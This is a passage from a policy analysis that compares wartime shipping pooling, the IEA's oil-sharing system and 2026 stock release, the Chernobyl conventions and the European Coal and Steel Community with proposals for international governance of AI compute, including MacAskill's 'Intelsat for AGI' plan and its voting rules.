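After the cut in consumption, the group is still 6 units short and must take them from reserves. Each member contributes in proportion to the reserves it is required to hold, which depend on its imports, so A covers 40 per cent of the gap and B covers 60 per cent. Each country's right to current supply is its permitted consumption minus its share of the gap. A has 9.4 units more than its right and must pass them to B. Both countries end up consuming 93 units, although the exporters cut off only B. B pays A for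 the oil at a price based on comparable commercial sales.

The system's most unusual feature is how it starts. Emergency measures go ahead unless the agency's Governing Board, made up of ministers or their delegates, votes to stop them. The secretariat first establishes that a trigger has been met. A committee of government representatives then reviews the data and reports to the Board. Each step has a 48-hour deadline, so the process takes at most eight days. Members have 15 days to carry out the measures. If the secretariat fails to act on a member's request, the Board can establish by majority that a trigger has been met.

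The agreement uses weighted voting. Every country has three basic votes, and another 100 are divided according to oil consumption. In the version of February 2022, which lists 30 of today's 32 members, the United States has 45 of the 190 votes, Japan 17 and Luxembourg 3. Stopping a group-wide emergency response takes 60 per cent of all votes and at least 68 of the 90 basic votes. At least 23 countries must therefore agree, so any eight, however small, can ensure that sharing begins. When only one member has lost its oil, 27 countries must agree to refuse help, so that member needs just three supporters. The United States cannot block sharing on its own in either case.

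These rules bind governments strongly, but only to duties they accepted in advance. Any new obligation requires unanimity. Governments also carry out the measures themselves, under their own laws and with the help of oil companies.

### Why members release stocks instead

Members of the International Energy Agency have never used its emergency oil-sharing system. In 1981 the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found errors in the system's data, no comprehensive way to settle price disputes, and misleading figures for emergency stocks. It also expected that in most disruptions the United States would have to divert imports to other members. The United States would gain, however, if exporters singled it out, as they had in 1973. A later GAO audit, *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System*, noted progress on several problems but found that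 others remained.

The trigger may also suit the oil market poorly. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Iea's Weakening System*, a country that loses one supplier bids for oil from others. The price rises everywhere, consumption falls, and the shortage is spread across so many countries that none may record a loss of 7 per cent. A crisis could then do great economic damage without triggering the sharing rules.

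Politics was a further obstacle. During the Gulf crisis of 1990, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* predicted that Japan, Germany and perhaps others would refuse if called on to share. That was an editorial's guess, and it was never tested. But a minister would understandably find it hard to explain to drivers at home why a tanker had to go to another country.

By then the members had a second method, selling oil from their emergency stocks at the same time. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), they had concluded that a prompt joint release would help in most disruptions, and they used such a plan in 1990–91 to make 2.5 million barrels a day available. A release can begin before the loss reaches 7 per cent, and nobody has to calculate who owes what to whom. Each government sells its own oil and receives the money, and the sale still lowers the price for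 everyone.

IEA members jointly released oil again in 2005 and 2011, and twice in 2022. In 2011, twelve members released about 60 million barrels in response to the war in Libya (Clayton, 2012). Members released 183 million barrels in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026).

The largest test began on 28 February 2026 with the American and Israeli war on Iran. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 11 March all 32 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels. The IEA (2026) breakdown adds up to 426 million, including promises of 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan. Canada offered to increase production instead of drawing on stocks. Each member submitted its own plan and set a timetable to suit its circumstances.

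The release was large but slow. By mid-October members had delivered about 330 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Spain had delivered 3.7 million of the 11.5 million barrels it had promised, according to Dnews (2026), a Greek news site citing Reuters. The United States complained to the other members that their plans would not hold down fuel prices. The remaining 71 million barrels or so are due by the end of February 2027, although Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) reports that supply already exceeds demand. Of the remaining barrels, 15 million are diesel, which is still scarce.

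The agency may have limited the damage, but the oil could not replace all that the war had cut off. Reuters' *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says* (2026) quotes one analyst who estimated that all reserves and commercial stocks could supply 4 to 6 million barrels a day, against a shortage of 5 to 8 million.

The episode also shows how members can use a shared emergency tool for their own purposes. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* explains that the system is not meant to influence prices. But in October the Trump administration, which wanted cheaper fuel before the midterm elections, pressed the G7 into agreeing to release up to 100 million more barrels, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). Analysts at JPMorgan thought that this mostly brought forward oil already promised.

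For over fifty years, members have kept a treaty that can force them to share oil, but have acted under a looser procedure that leaves each in charge of its own stocks. The treaty counts as pooling because its rules can send one state's oil to another over the first state's objection, while the releases are coordinated national decisions. Every member agreed to the 2026 release, but the treaty's sharing system could have started even if 22 of the 30 listed members had voted against it.

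### Two conventions after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout. Governments then moved unusually fast. Experts drafted two treaties in Vienna that summer, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted both at a special session on 26 September. The United States and the Soviet Union signed them the same day. It helped that the agency had already published non-binding guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985.

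The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The country where the accident happened must immediately tell the states that may be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the IAEA. It must also send further information as it becomes available, such as the likely cause, the amount released and the weather. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily.

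The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency lets a state ask others for experts, equipment or medical treatment. The others must decide promptly whether they can help and on what terms, but they may refuse. The requesting state normally keeps overall direction of the operation within its own territory.

Neither convention gives foreigners a say in how a reactor runs or whether it should shut down. Both are much weaker than the American plan of 1946 for an international authority over atomic energy. After Chernobyl, no state needed another's reactors in the way the Allies had needed one another's ships. Neighbours mainly wanted a warning, and a promise to give one requires little of a state until an accident happens. That probably explains why Cold War rivals could agree within five months, and why both conventions are still in force.

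Although its duties are modest, the notification convention is a useful model for the American and Chinese channel for AI incidents, which leaves open the question of what to report. The convention bases this on an incident's effect on other countries, so countries can report an incident without first agreeing on its cause or admitting fault.

### Allies, rivals and time

Both cases of pooling involved countries on the same side. The Allies of 1918 faced a common enemy, and the founders of the IEA feared the same exporters. Rivals agreed only on the conventions, which involve the least sharing of the three. These cases give no reason to expect rivals to pool a vital resource, though three cases are too few to show that they never would.

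In both pools, the country with the most to give also had its own reason to give it. Britain sent ships to Italy because an Italian collapse would have made the war harder for Britain. The United States accepted a treaty that would usually require it to divert oil to others, in return for insurance against another embargo aimed at itself. The United States, which holds most of the world's AI compute, would have a similar reason to share it with allies whose banks or power grids it relied on, but a much weaker reason to share it with China.

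About thirteen months passed between the start of the submarine campaign and the Council's first meeting, and about as long between the oil embargo and the IEA agreement. That is longer than Chatham House's account of short political openings might suggest. Governments had time because the danger lasted. Submarines were still sinking ships in March 1918, and importers still feared another embargo in November 1974. An AI incident that ended within a week would be more like Chernobyl, and governments might accept only a duty to report the next one.

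It also mattered whether lending used up the resource. A ship that carried grain to France could return to British service if it survived the voyage, but oil can be burned only once. By mid-October 2026 the American reserve had fallen to 282.7 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982, according to Al Bayan. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reports a government auditor's warning that the reserve is also ageing and has no target size. A government that has drawn down its reserve for others has less to share or use itself in the next emergency.

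Although ships can be reused, the shipping council disappeared within months of the Armistice because it depended on the war and on the consent of a few ministers. The IEA had a treaty, a permanent staff and work to do between crises. It survived partly by finding a milder method when its members avoided the original one.

### How far compute resembles ships and oil

Compute is more like ships than oil, because lending it does not use it up. It is also easier to lend than a ship was in 1918, since a hospital in Rome can use a data centre in Ohio remotely. If a major cloud provider failed, governments could list their most urgent needs, compare them by a common standard, and assign the remaining computing time much as the Council assigned cargo space. But some jobs would be hard to move, because software written for Nvidia's chips often needs reworking before it runs on Huawei's.

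A more serious difficulty is that governments do not yet direct AI compute. By the end of 1917 the British shipping ministry controlled every voyage of every British ship, and Salter calls such national control the indispensable condition of the Allied system. Ministers today could agree on a joint plan for compute and then find they had no legal power to move a paying customer off a private company's machines. To pool compute, governments would first need national emergency powers over data centres.

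The IEA's reserve duty would also need a different form, because unused computing time cannot be stored. States could instead promise to free a share of their capacity at short notice by interrupting less urgent work. If each had to free 5 per cent, the United States would contribute roughly 640,000 H100-equivalents, based on its three-quarter share of the 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's count. As in the oil market, the trigger would be hard to set because a chip shortage may raise rental prices long before any country records a measurable loss of computing time.

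These cases least resemble a crisis that calls for less computing. The Allies and the oil importers pooled ships and oil so that they could keep using them. After a loss of control over an AI system, governments might instead want everyone to stop certain uses, and the earlier cases offer little guidance on that. A state that secretly continued a training run while its rivals paused might gain a lead they could not close. Neither the shipping council nor the IEA, where cheating would have gained a member some extra oil, had to guard against a member that could gain so much.

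## What is the difference between intergovernmental and supranational control?

The shipping council of 1918 and the IEA both relied on governments to carry out joint decisions. In the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951, an independent body could give orders directly to mines and steelworks and fine those that disobeyed. It also had emergency powers to share out coal and steel in a shortage and to limit production in a glut. The power to limit production is especially relevant to a crisis that calls for less computing, for which neither earlier pool offers a precedent.

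### Six tests

Most international bodies have features of both forms of control, so it helps to ask six separate questions.

| Question | Intergovernmental control | Supranational control |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the decision-makers? | Each government sends its own representative, whom it can instruct and recall | Governments may choose the members but cannot instruct them or recall them early |
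| Can the others outvote a state? | No, each state has a veto | Yes, and the decision still binds it |
| Do decisions bind directly? | They bind governments, which then give the orders at home | They bind companies and people without a further national law |
| Who pays? | Governments, which can withhold their contributions | The body raises its own revenue |
| Who judges disputes? | The governments themselves, or an arbitrator they all accept | A permanent court that one side can use without the other's consent |
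| Can a state leave? | Yes, at short notice | Only after a fixed term or a common procedure |

One sign of intergovernmental control is that governments can instruct and recall the members of an international body. Appointing them is not enough, because governments nearly always choose the members of supranational bodies too. A government can recall an ambassador the day after she votes against its wishes, but a judge with a fixed term stays in office after ruling against it.

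Direct effect matters a great deal for compute because private companies own most of the chips. Suppose a joint body decides that a data centre in Ohio must stop a training run. If the decision binds only the US government, the government needs a law that lets it stop the company, and the run continues until it has one. If the decision binds the company directly, the company breaks the law by continuing, and an American court has to enforce the order.

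Whether a body is intergovernmental or supranational depends on how its decision-makers are appointed, how they vote, and whether their decisions have direct effect in national law. Its funding, courts and exit rules determine how easily a state can escape a decision it dislikes. A body with strong formal powers is still weak if its largest member can stop paying or leave within a year. But a right to leave does not make a body intergovernmental. Britain left the European Union (EU), and EU law still bound the states that stayed.

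Many bodies combine intergovernmental and supranational features. IEA members can be outvoted in an emergency, but government representatives cast the votes and governments carry out the result. The UN Security Council can bind states that have no seat on it, but five countries hold a veto. Classifying such cases takes judgement, and Hooghe and Marks (2016) warn in *Measuring International Authority* that even words like "represent" and "budget" are hard to apply consistently across organisations.

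Fully supranational bodies are very rare. Klabbers (2019), in *The European Union in the Law of International Organizations*, points out that lawyers treat "supranational" as a category even though the EU is its only member. He cites the Dutch lawyer Henry Schermers, who argued in 1972 that even the European Communities were not quite fully supranational, and that only the East African Community, which collapsed in 1977, was comparable. Nearly all the evidence on how supranational control works therefore comes from Europe.

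### How the Community worked

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in Paris on 18 April 1951. Jean Monnet, a French planning official, had drafted the plan, and the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had announced it. France wanted German coal for its steelworks and feared that German heavy industry would again dominate Europe. The Allies had been supervising the Ruhr's industry, but the United States intended to make West Germany a sovereign state (Alter and Steinberg, 2007, *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*). France accepted outside control over its own industry to keep some control over Germany's. For West Germany, the treaty replaced Allied supervision with rules that also applied to France.

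Under the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), the High Authority ran the Community. Governments jointly chose eight of its nine members, who then elected the ninth. No country could have more than two members. Members served six years, could not take instructions from any government, and had to stay out of the coal and steel business during their term and for three years afterwards. Five of the nine votes were enough for a decision.

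The High Authority could issue decisions, which were binding in every detail, and recommendations, which set a binding aim but let the recipient choose the means. It could also inspect companies' records and fine them. National authorities had to enforce the fines after checking only that the decision imposing them was genuine, and only the Community's Court could suspend enforcement. The Community could thus control how mines and steelworks operated while their owners kept them. Most forms of pooled compute would also require control without a transfer of ownership.

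Ministers from the six governments sat in the Council. Monnet had wanted a far more independent High Authority, but the Dutch insisted on a body of ministers to restrain it, according to Alter and Steinberg. The High Authority needed the Council's consent for its most important measures. Consent normally took four of the six votes, including the vote of a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. A tied proposal could still pass if two such countries supported it. In practice, the large producers were France and West Germany, so a proposal could pass over the objection of one of them but not both.

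National parliaments sent 78 delegates to an Assembly, which debated the High Authority's annual report and could dismiss the whole High Authority by a vote of censure. Censure required two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all delegates. Governments, not the Assembly, chose the replacements.

The governments appointed the Court's seven judges by agreement for six-year terms. Governments, the Council and individual companies could all challenge the High Authority before the Court. The judges could annul a decision that exceeded the High Authority's powers, but they could not normally review its assessment of the economy. When the High Authority found early on that steelmakers widely ignored the rule against deviating from published prices, it allowed deviations of up to 2.5 per cent. French and Italian producers sued, and the Court annulled the allowance. Alter and Steinberg find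 it ironic that only the High Authority was really being held to the Community's rules.

Governments were harder to discipline than companies. If a state broke the treaty, the High Authority could record the breach and set a deadline, and the state could appeal to the Court. After that, the High Authority needed the approval of two-thirds of the Council before it could withhold money from the state or let other members retaliate. The Court could take years to change a government's policy. A Dutch coal association challenged a West German bonus for miners in 1956, the Court ruled against the bonus in 1961, and West Germany abolished it in 1964.

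The High Authority funded itself by charging coal and steel producers a levy of up to 1 per cent of the average value of their output, and it could also borrow, so governments could not cut off its money by delaying their contributions. For comparison, 1 per cent of the big cloud companies' expected capital spending in 2026 would be about $5.3 billion.

The treaty was to last fifty years and had no withdrawal clause. The Community was largely supranational on five of the six tests. The sixth, voting, was mixed because governments could not outvote the High Authority on routine matters but could block it on major ones.

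### Two rules for emergencies

Under Article 58 of the treaty, if demand fell, milder measures failed and the Community faced a "manifest crisis", the High Authority could set production quotas with the Council's consent. It had to distribute them fairly among companies, and it could fine any company that broke its quota up to the value of the excess output. It could also charge companies for output above a reference level and use the money to support those whose production had dropped. Quotas were easier to end than to introduce, because if the High Authority proposed ending them, only a unanimous Council could keep them in place.

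In a serious shortage, Article 59 required the High Authority to propose measures unless every minister on the Council objected. The Council could then set priorities and divide the available coal and steel, but only by unanimous vote. If the ministers failed to agree, the High Authority divided the supplies among the six countries according to their consumption and exports, regardless of where the mines and steelworks were. Each government distributed its share within its own country. A company that diverted goods or failed to deliver them faced a fine of up to twice their value.

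A deadlock among ministers therefore left companies free to produce during a glut, but gave the decision to the High Authority during a shortage. Europe was short of coal and steel in 1950, so the founders expected shortages and made them easier to deal with.

A rule like Article 59 would suit the failure of a major cloud provider. If ministers could not agree within a few days, a joint body would allocate machine time according to each country's normal use, and a country that hosted most of the data centres would get no priority. A rule like Article 58 would suit a loss of control over an AI system, but it would give the least protection when governments disagreed about the danger, because dangerous training runs could continue during a deadlock.

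### The coal crisis of 1959

The shortage that Article 59 was meant to address never became critical. Cheaper shipping brought in American coal, and customers switched to oil and gas. Unsold stocks at the mines rose from 7 million tons in 1957 to 22 million in 1958. Belgium, with its outdated pits in Wallonia, was the worst affected.

The High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis, which would let the Authority limit production and imports. Belgium wanted help, but the others had reasons to hesitate. According to Time's *Western Europe Old Habits*, West Germany's economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, preferred tariffs on coal from outside the Community and taxes on competing fuels. Italy and Luxembourg wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. French officials hinted that they might not obey an order to cut production, because the cut would put French miners out of work to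 help Belgian miners.

On 14 May 1959, ministers from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for the High Authority's plan, and ministers from France, West Germany and Italy voted against it, according to Laybourn's report in Le Monde, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (1959). A later history, CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997), describes all six countries as opposed to direct intervention, but Laybourn's report gives each country's vote and describes how the French chairman pressed the hesitant Luxembourg minister for an answer.

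The voting rule decided the outcome. If either France or West Germany had changed sides, the plan would have had four votes, including one from a large producer, and would have passed. If Italy had changed sides instead, the plan would also have had four votes, but none from a large producer, so it would still have failed.

Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, told reporters that most ministers thought the crisis was limited and would soon ease. He said they had refused to let the High Authority exercise new powers, although the treaty had contained them for eight years. Belgium had threatened to close off its coal market if ministers found no solution, so they approved special aid the same evening. The aid included up to $5 million for partly unemployed miners and permission for the Belgian government to subsidise coal. From then on, the High Authority handled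 the crisis case by case.

The governments that refused did not break the treaty. The High Authority was independent of governments in its daily work, but it could not use its strongest emergency power without their consent.

### Steel quotas in 1980

Demand for steel began to fall in 1974. In the first year, prices inside the Community dropped by 40 per cent and export prices by 50 per cent. Governments had expanded their steelworks expecting further growth, and they now used subsidies to keep unprofitable companies in business. Each company also had an incentive to keep its furnaces running, even though the extra output lowered prices further for everybody.

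By this time the European Commission had taken over the High Authority's functions. From 1977 the Commission relied on minimum prices for some products and voluntary limits on deliveries, under a plan named after the commissioner Étienne Davignon. Some competitive producers ignored the limits or gave secret rebates. In 1980 demand slumped again. Norman Tebbit, a British industry minister, told the House of Commons that producers, mainly German and Italian, had been reluctant to accept tighter voluntary limits and that mutual confidence had broken down (Hansard, 1981).

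Early in October 1980, the Commission asked for quotas under Article 58. Every government except West Germany's agreed. The treaty did not require unanimity, but ministers met three times to get it and succeeded on 30 October. Alter and Steinberg date the decision to 1981, but by Tebbit's account the quotas already covered the last quarter of 1980.

The Commission gave a quota to every company that made more than 6,000 tonnes of steel a quarter. It set each quota by taking the company's best output in the same months of the previous three years and applying a cut. It aimed to bring total production in the last quarter of 1980 about 14 per cent below that of a year earlier. Smaller companies could produce freely but had to report their output, and the Commission hired inspectors to check the returns. Companies could also go to court. In *Padana v Commission* (1982), the Italian steelmaker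 Padana disputed before the European Court of Justice, among other things, that there had been a manifest crisis.

West Germany gave way partly to preserve European unity, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *West German steel industry bows to limits on production*. Its steel companies were efficient and received few subsidies, and it did not want them to shrink so that heavily subsidised competitors could survive. Before agreeing, it therefore negotiated a policy of phasing out state aid in return. The following March, ministers resolved that no new aid schemes should start after 1 July 1983, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1981).

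Member states had to bargain again over every renewal of the quotas. In June 1983 ministers extended them by one month to keep the market stable while talks continued. Britain said it would agree to a longer, comprehensive extension only if member states made firm commitments to cut capacity (Hansard (1983)).

### What changed between the two crises

Alter and Steinberg give four reasons why governments agreed in 1980 after refusing in 1959. The governments had all come to believe that demand would not recover and that Europe had too many steelworks. They had also spent several years on expensive national measures that did not work, and were glad to let officials in Brussels take the blame for closures. American complaints about cheap European steel affected them all, so a common position was useful. Finally, the treaty would expire in 2002, which limited the risk that the Commission would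 keep its new powers permanently.

The first two reasons fit Wilkinson and colleagues' argument that lasting cooperation after a crisis depends on widely shared harm and agreed facts. In 1959, the harm fell mainly on Belgium, and ministers disagreed about how long it would last. By 1980, governments agreed on both points. The formal decision took less than a month because the procedure had existed since 1951. But the crisis was already six years old by then, and governments had used up most of their national options before turning to the procedure.

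Once governments had agreed, supranational powers let the Commission assign quotas to individual companies, send inspectors and impose fines without waiting for nine parliaments to legislate. An intergovernmental council would have had to rely on each government to restrain its own steelmakers, even though governments were already spending large sums to keep them open.

The quotas' effect is less clear. Alter and Steinberg report that companies and governments continued to break the rules on prices, quotas and subsidies, and they cite a study that credits market changes, rather than enforcement, with ending the cheating on prices. Europe did close many old steelworks in the 1980s, with public money to soften the effects. When steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, governments refused to give the Commission such powers again. The Commission tried to arrange voluntary capacity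 cuts of 19 million tonnes, found only 11 million and gave up in October 1994, according to European Sources Online.

The steel quotas are a closer precedent for limits on AI training than the pooling of ships or oil, because every member had to produce less and each could gain by cheating. But a steelmaker that cheated gained only extra sales, far less than a state might gain from a secret training run. Cheating was also easier to detect, because steel production can be checked against deliveries and stocks, while a data centre's power use does not show whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

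### Three explanations of why states pool authority

The political scientist Ernst Haas based his theory of neofunctionalism on the Community's early years. In his theory, states hand over one limited task and then find that it cannot be done well unless they also hand over related ones, an effect he called spillover. Companies and unions that benefit from common rules start to lobby at the European level, and officials of the joint body propose further steps. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, stress that Haas thought the process was irregular and full of conflict, and that it depended on democracy and on interest groups that could organise freely.

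For compute, Haas's theory would predict that supranational control grows from a small technical beginning. Suppose several democracies set up a joint register of large data centres. Its staff would find that the register missed foreign customers who rented chips, and would ask for access to cloud contracts. Cloud companies facing different inspections in every country might support a single inspector. After some years, the register could become a regulator that nobody had planned. The theory predicts much less growth of this kind between the United States and China, because Chinese companies and citizens cannot freely press their government to transfer power abroad.

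The experience with coal and steel gave the theory little support. Alter and Steinberg find that companies and unions did not transfer their loyalties even after the interventions of the 1980s. Haas himself lost confidence in the theory in the 1960s, when President Charles de Gaulle of France blocked further transfers of power, and in the 1970s Haas called it obsolescent. Interest in his work revived in the mid-1980s, when member states agreed on the Single European Act, a treaty that deepened the common market. Ruggie and colleagues add that spillover works best while the public pays little attention. An AI catastrophe would draw intense public attention, so even democracies might find spillover hardest to use just after a crisis.

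Andrew Moravcsik, another American political scientist, treats governments as the main actors in his theory of liberal intergovernmentalism. Each government decides what it wants under pressure from domestic interests, mainly economic ones. Governments then bargain, and those that need an agreement least get the best terms. They give powers to a joint body only to make sure that the others keep their promises. The two crises fit this account well. France and West Germany refused in 1959 because they would have lost more from quotas than they gained, and West Germany agreed in 1980 in return for limits on other countries' subsidies.

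On this view, the United States would largely set the terms for compute. It needs other countries' chips the least, so it would probably accept common limits only if they also slowed its rivals, and would handle its own enforcement. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could still ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to models, because American companies cannot expand without the machines and chips these countries supply. States are most likely to delegate control to a joint body on a narrow matter, such as counting chips, where each side badly wants to catch the other cheating.

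A newer theory combines the other two. In *Failing forward*, Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021) describe a cycle they first identified in the euro crisis. Governments with different aims agree to the minimum that all can accept, which creates an incomplete institution. Its gaps contribute to a later crisis. Governments then repair the institution with another minimal deal, and over several rounds it gains authority. Their main example is the euro, whose members shared a currency long before they shared much responsibility for failing banks.

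The authors expect this pattern only when a crisis affects many members, is unfamiliar and seems to threaten the survival of existing arrangements. The joint body should already have some authority, so that it has a part in designing the repair. Members must also stand to lose a lot by going back to national solutions. Even then the cycle can fail, and the authors give as examples Britain's exit from the EU and the EU's weak response to attacks on the rule of law in Hungary and Poland.

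A severe AI incident could easily meet the condition on the crisis itself. The other two conditions are not met, because no joint body has authority over compute and governments could return to national policy without losing anything. The US–China incident channel could become the first incomplete institution. If a later accident showed that neither side had told the other enough, they might add common definitions, then inspections, then perhaps some say over large training runs. But the cycle continues only if each failure leaves the participants able and willing to try again. Governments can follow a failed bank rescue with a better one, but some AI failures might be too destructive to allow another attempt, or might give one country such a large lead that it no longer needs a deal.

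Of the three theories, Moravcsik's best explains the Community's two emergency votes and requires the fewest institutions that do not yet exist, so it is the best guide to what rivals might do in the first months after an AI crisis. The theories of Haas and of Jones and colleagues are more useful for understanding what could happen afterwards, if the first deal creates a body with staff and powers.

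### What the Community rested on

Haas doubted early on that other parts of the world could copy Europe. In *International Integration* (1961) he asked whether the methods developed in Luxembourg and Brussels would work in Accra, Bangkok or the UN, and he concluded that integration elsewhere would follow impulses of its own. A worldwide body for AI compute would lack several things on which the Community relied:

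- The six countries had a common market in the goods they regulated. They had agreed to remove tariffs and quotas on coal and steel among themselves, so a company that accepted the rules gained customers abroad. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and a joint body would have no shared market to offer or withhold.
- Their Court could rule against a government without its consent to the particular case, and national authorities enforced its judgments. Washington and Beijing accept no such court over their data centres.
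- All six were democracies with elected parliaments, independent courts and companies that could sue. Officials from one country could read another's laws and expect them to apply. China and the United States have no comparable basis for trusting each other's inspectors and records.
- France and West Germany were both large producers, and neither could block a measure alone. If an AI body copied the Community's rule that a majority must include a member with a fifth of production, only the United States would have a large enough share of compute, and it would have a veto over everything.
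- The United States supported the Community from outside. It backed Monnet's plan, and Leucht (2008) traces how networks of American and European officials and experts shaped the treaty. American forces also protected Western Europe, so France could share control of its steel with a recent enemy without relying on German goodwill alone. No outside power could give the United States and China a similar guarantee against each other.

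## How would a jointly governed project to build AI work?

The Coal and Steel Community controlled mines and steelworks owned by private and state companies. Some proposals for AI go further and would have states pay for data centres together, train advanced models in them and decide jointly how to use the results. The most detailed plan, published with a draft treaty in January 2026, comes from the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

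MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI". He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was an international organisation, founded in 1964, that built the first global network of communications satellites.

### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill sets out a plan in case some event suddenly changes political sentiment and leaders set up an international project in a hurry. He says the specifics are almost certainly wrong, but offers them so that people have something concrete to criticise.

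The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because the chip industry depends on them. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to improve the chances that China will join later. Other governments and very large companies could become members by investing and accepting the rules. Taiwan could join as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization.

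Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations outside the project without the organisation's approval. They would also have to let the organisation check that the model could not automate much AI research. The limit is twice Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train Grok 4, and 100,000 H100 chips running at their rated speed would reach it in about four months.

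The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. It would eventually build superintelligence, which is a surprising aim for a plan meant to reduce risk. MacAskill argues that a developer far ahead of everyone else can stop for a few months at a dangerous point, and he would accept an earlier AGI in exchange for that chance to pause. The plan fails if a rival steals the weights or trains in secret, because the project would then have sped up AI without gaining the time to pause.

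Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Most AI compute is in the United States today, so the other eight founders would have to build much more. All nine would hold off-switches for the data centres. The project would also split the encrypted model weights among them, so that nobody could use the weights unless six founders agreed. Both measures should stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds, but the draft treaty mentions neither. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the off-switches. Each founder could instead own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy only that share.

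Countries that did not join would still have rights if they were "in good standing", meaning they did no unauthorised training above the limit and did not attack members. They could use the project's models over the internet and trade in AI products. They would also receive a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Only members would have a guaranteed right to buy advanced chips. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

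The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips from a joint project. The other founders could also threaten to withhold lithography machines or close their markets to American AI. MacAskill thinks such threats would become credible if leaders expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates sharply. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as just another invention like electricity, in which case sharing the costs would be the stronger argument for joining.

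He is unsure whether the project is a good idea. It could become bureaucratic, and it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He has grown more hesitant since he first wrote the plan, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that companies will learn to make AI follow human intentions for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought does not plan to continue this line of research.

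The plan best suits a crisis in which one country suddenly takes the lead in AI, because it offers the others a share in the leader's success. If the crisis were a loss of control over an AI system, governments would struggle to persuade frightened voters to fund the largest training run in history.

### Who could outvote whom

Votes in the organisation would follow ownership. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. States in good standing would receive 10 per cent, half divided equally and half according to population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to new members.

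Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make or block them alone. The draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including choosing the company, setting the principles the AI must follow, releasing a model or its weights, excluding a would-be member and changing the treaty. Its list of major decisions does not include changing the 10^27 limit or permitting outside training runs, so the United States could apparently exempt its own companies from the ban by its own vote.

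The plan's main text also requires two thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. Six of the nine must vote in favour, so any four can block a decision, whatever their size. For example, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the Netherlands could together stop the United States from releasing a model.

The eight smaller founders could not block a decision by votes alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes and they would have only 15 per cent. Everyone outside the founding group would together have 33 per cent, which also falls just short. If all nine founders agreed, their 67 per cent would let them overrule everyone else, even if China bought every share on sale. But if the eight held equal stakes and one of them objected, the remaining founders would have about 65 per cent and would need support from elsewhere.

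All this assumes that governments buy the 23 per cent, since companies may also buy shares but get no vote. The position of states in good standing is unclear, because the treaty distributes votes by ownership but lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership. The table shows how much depends on these two points.

| Who holds the 23 per cent | Do states in good standing vote? | US share of votes cast | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
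|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 52.0% | No |
| Governments | No | 57.8% | No |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 77.6% | Yes |

In the last two cases, the founders' separate approval is the only check on the United States, but the draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two thirds of the votes. Before any shares were sold, the United States could therefore rewrite the treaty by itself. Other governments could prevent this by buying slightly more than 1 of the 23 percentage points, or slightly more than 11 if states in good standing had no vote. Putting the founders' rule into the treaty would be safer.

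Most countries would have little influence even under the stricter rule. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. States in good standing would share 10 per cent, half of it split equally. If 180 states qualified, each would get less than 0.03 per cent from that half. MacAskill acknowledges that the plan under-represents most of humanity, but he doubts that the United States would accept less than a majority.

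The imbalance also helps the organisation act quickly. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries can gain most of the benefits of a joint project through real influence over a few decisions, while the United States runs everything else. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of slow bureaucracy, but it works only if those decisions include the most important ones, such as the training limit and the exemptions from it.

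The organisation would be mostly intergovernmental by the tests used for the Coal and Steel Community. Government representatives would sit on the board, although each could be outvoted, and each member would have to impose the training ban at home. The draft provides no court for disputes and no rule on how a member may leave.

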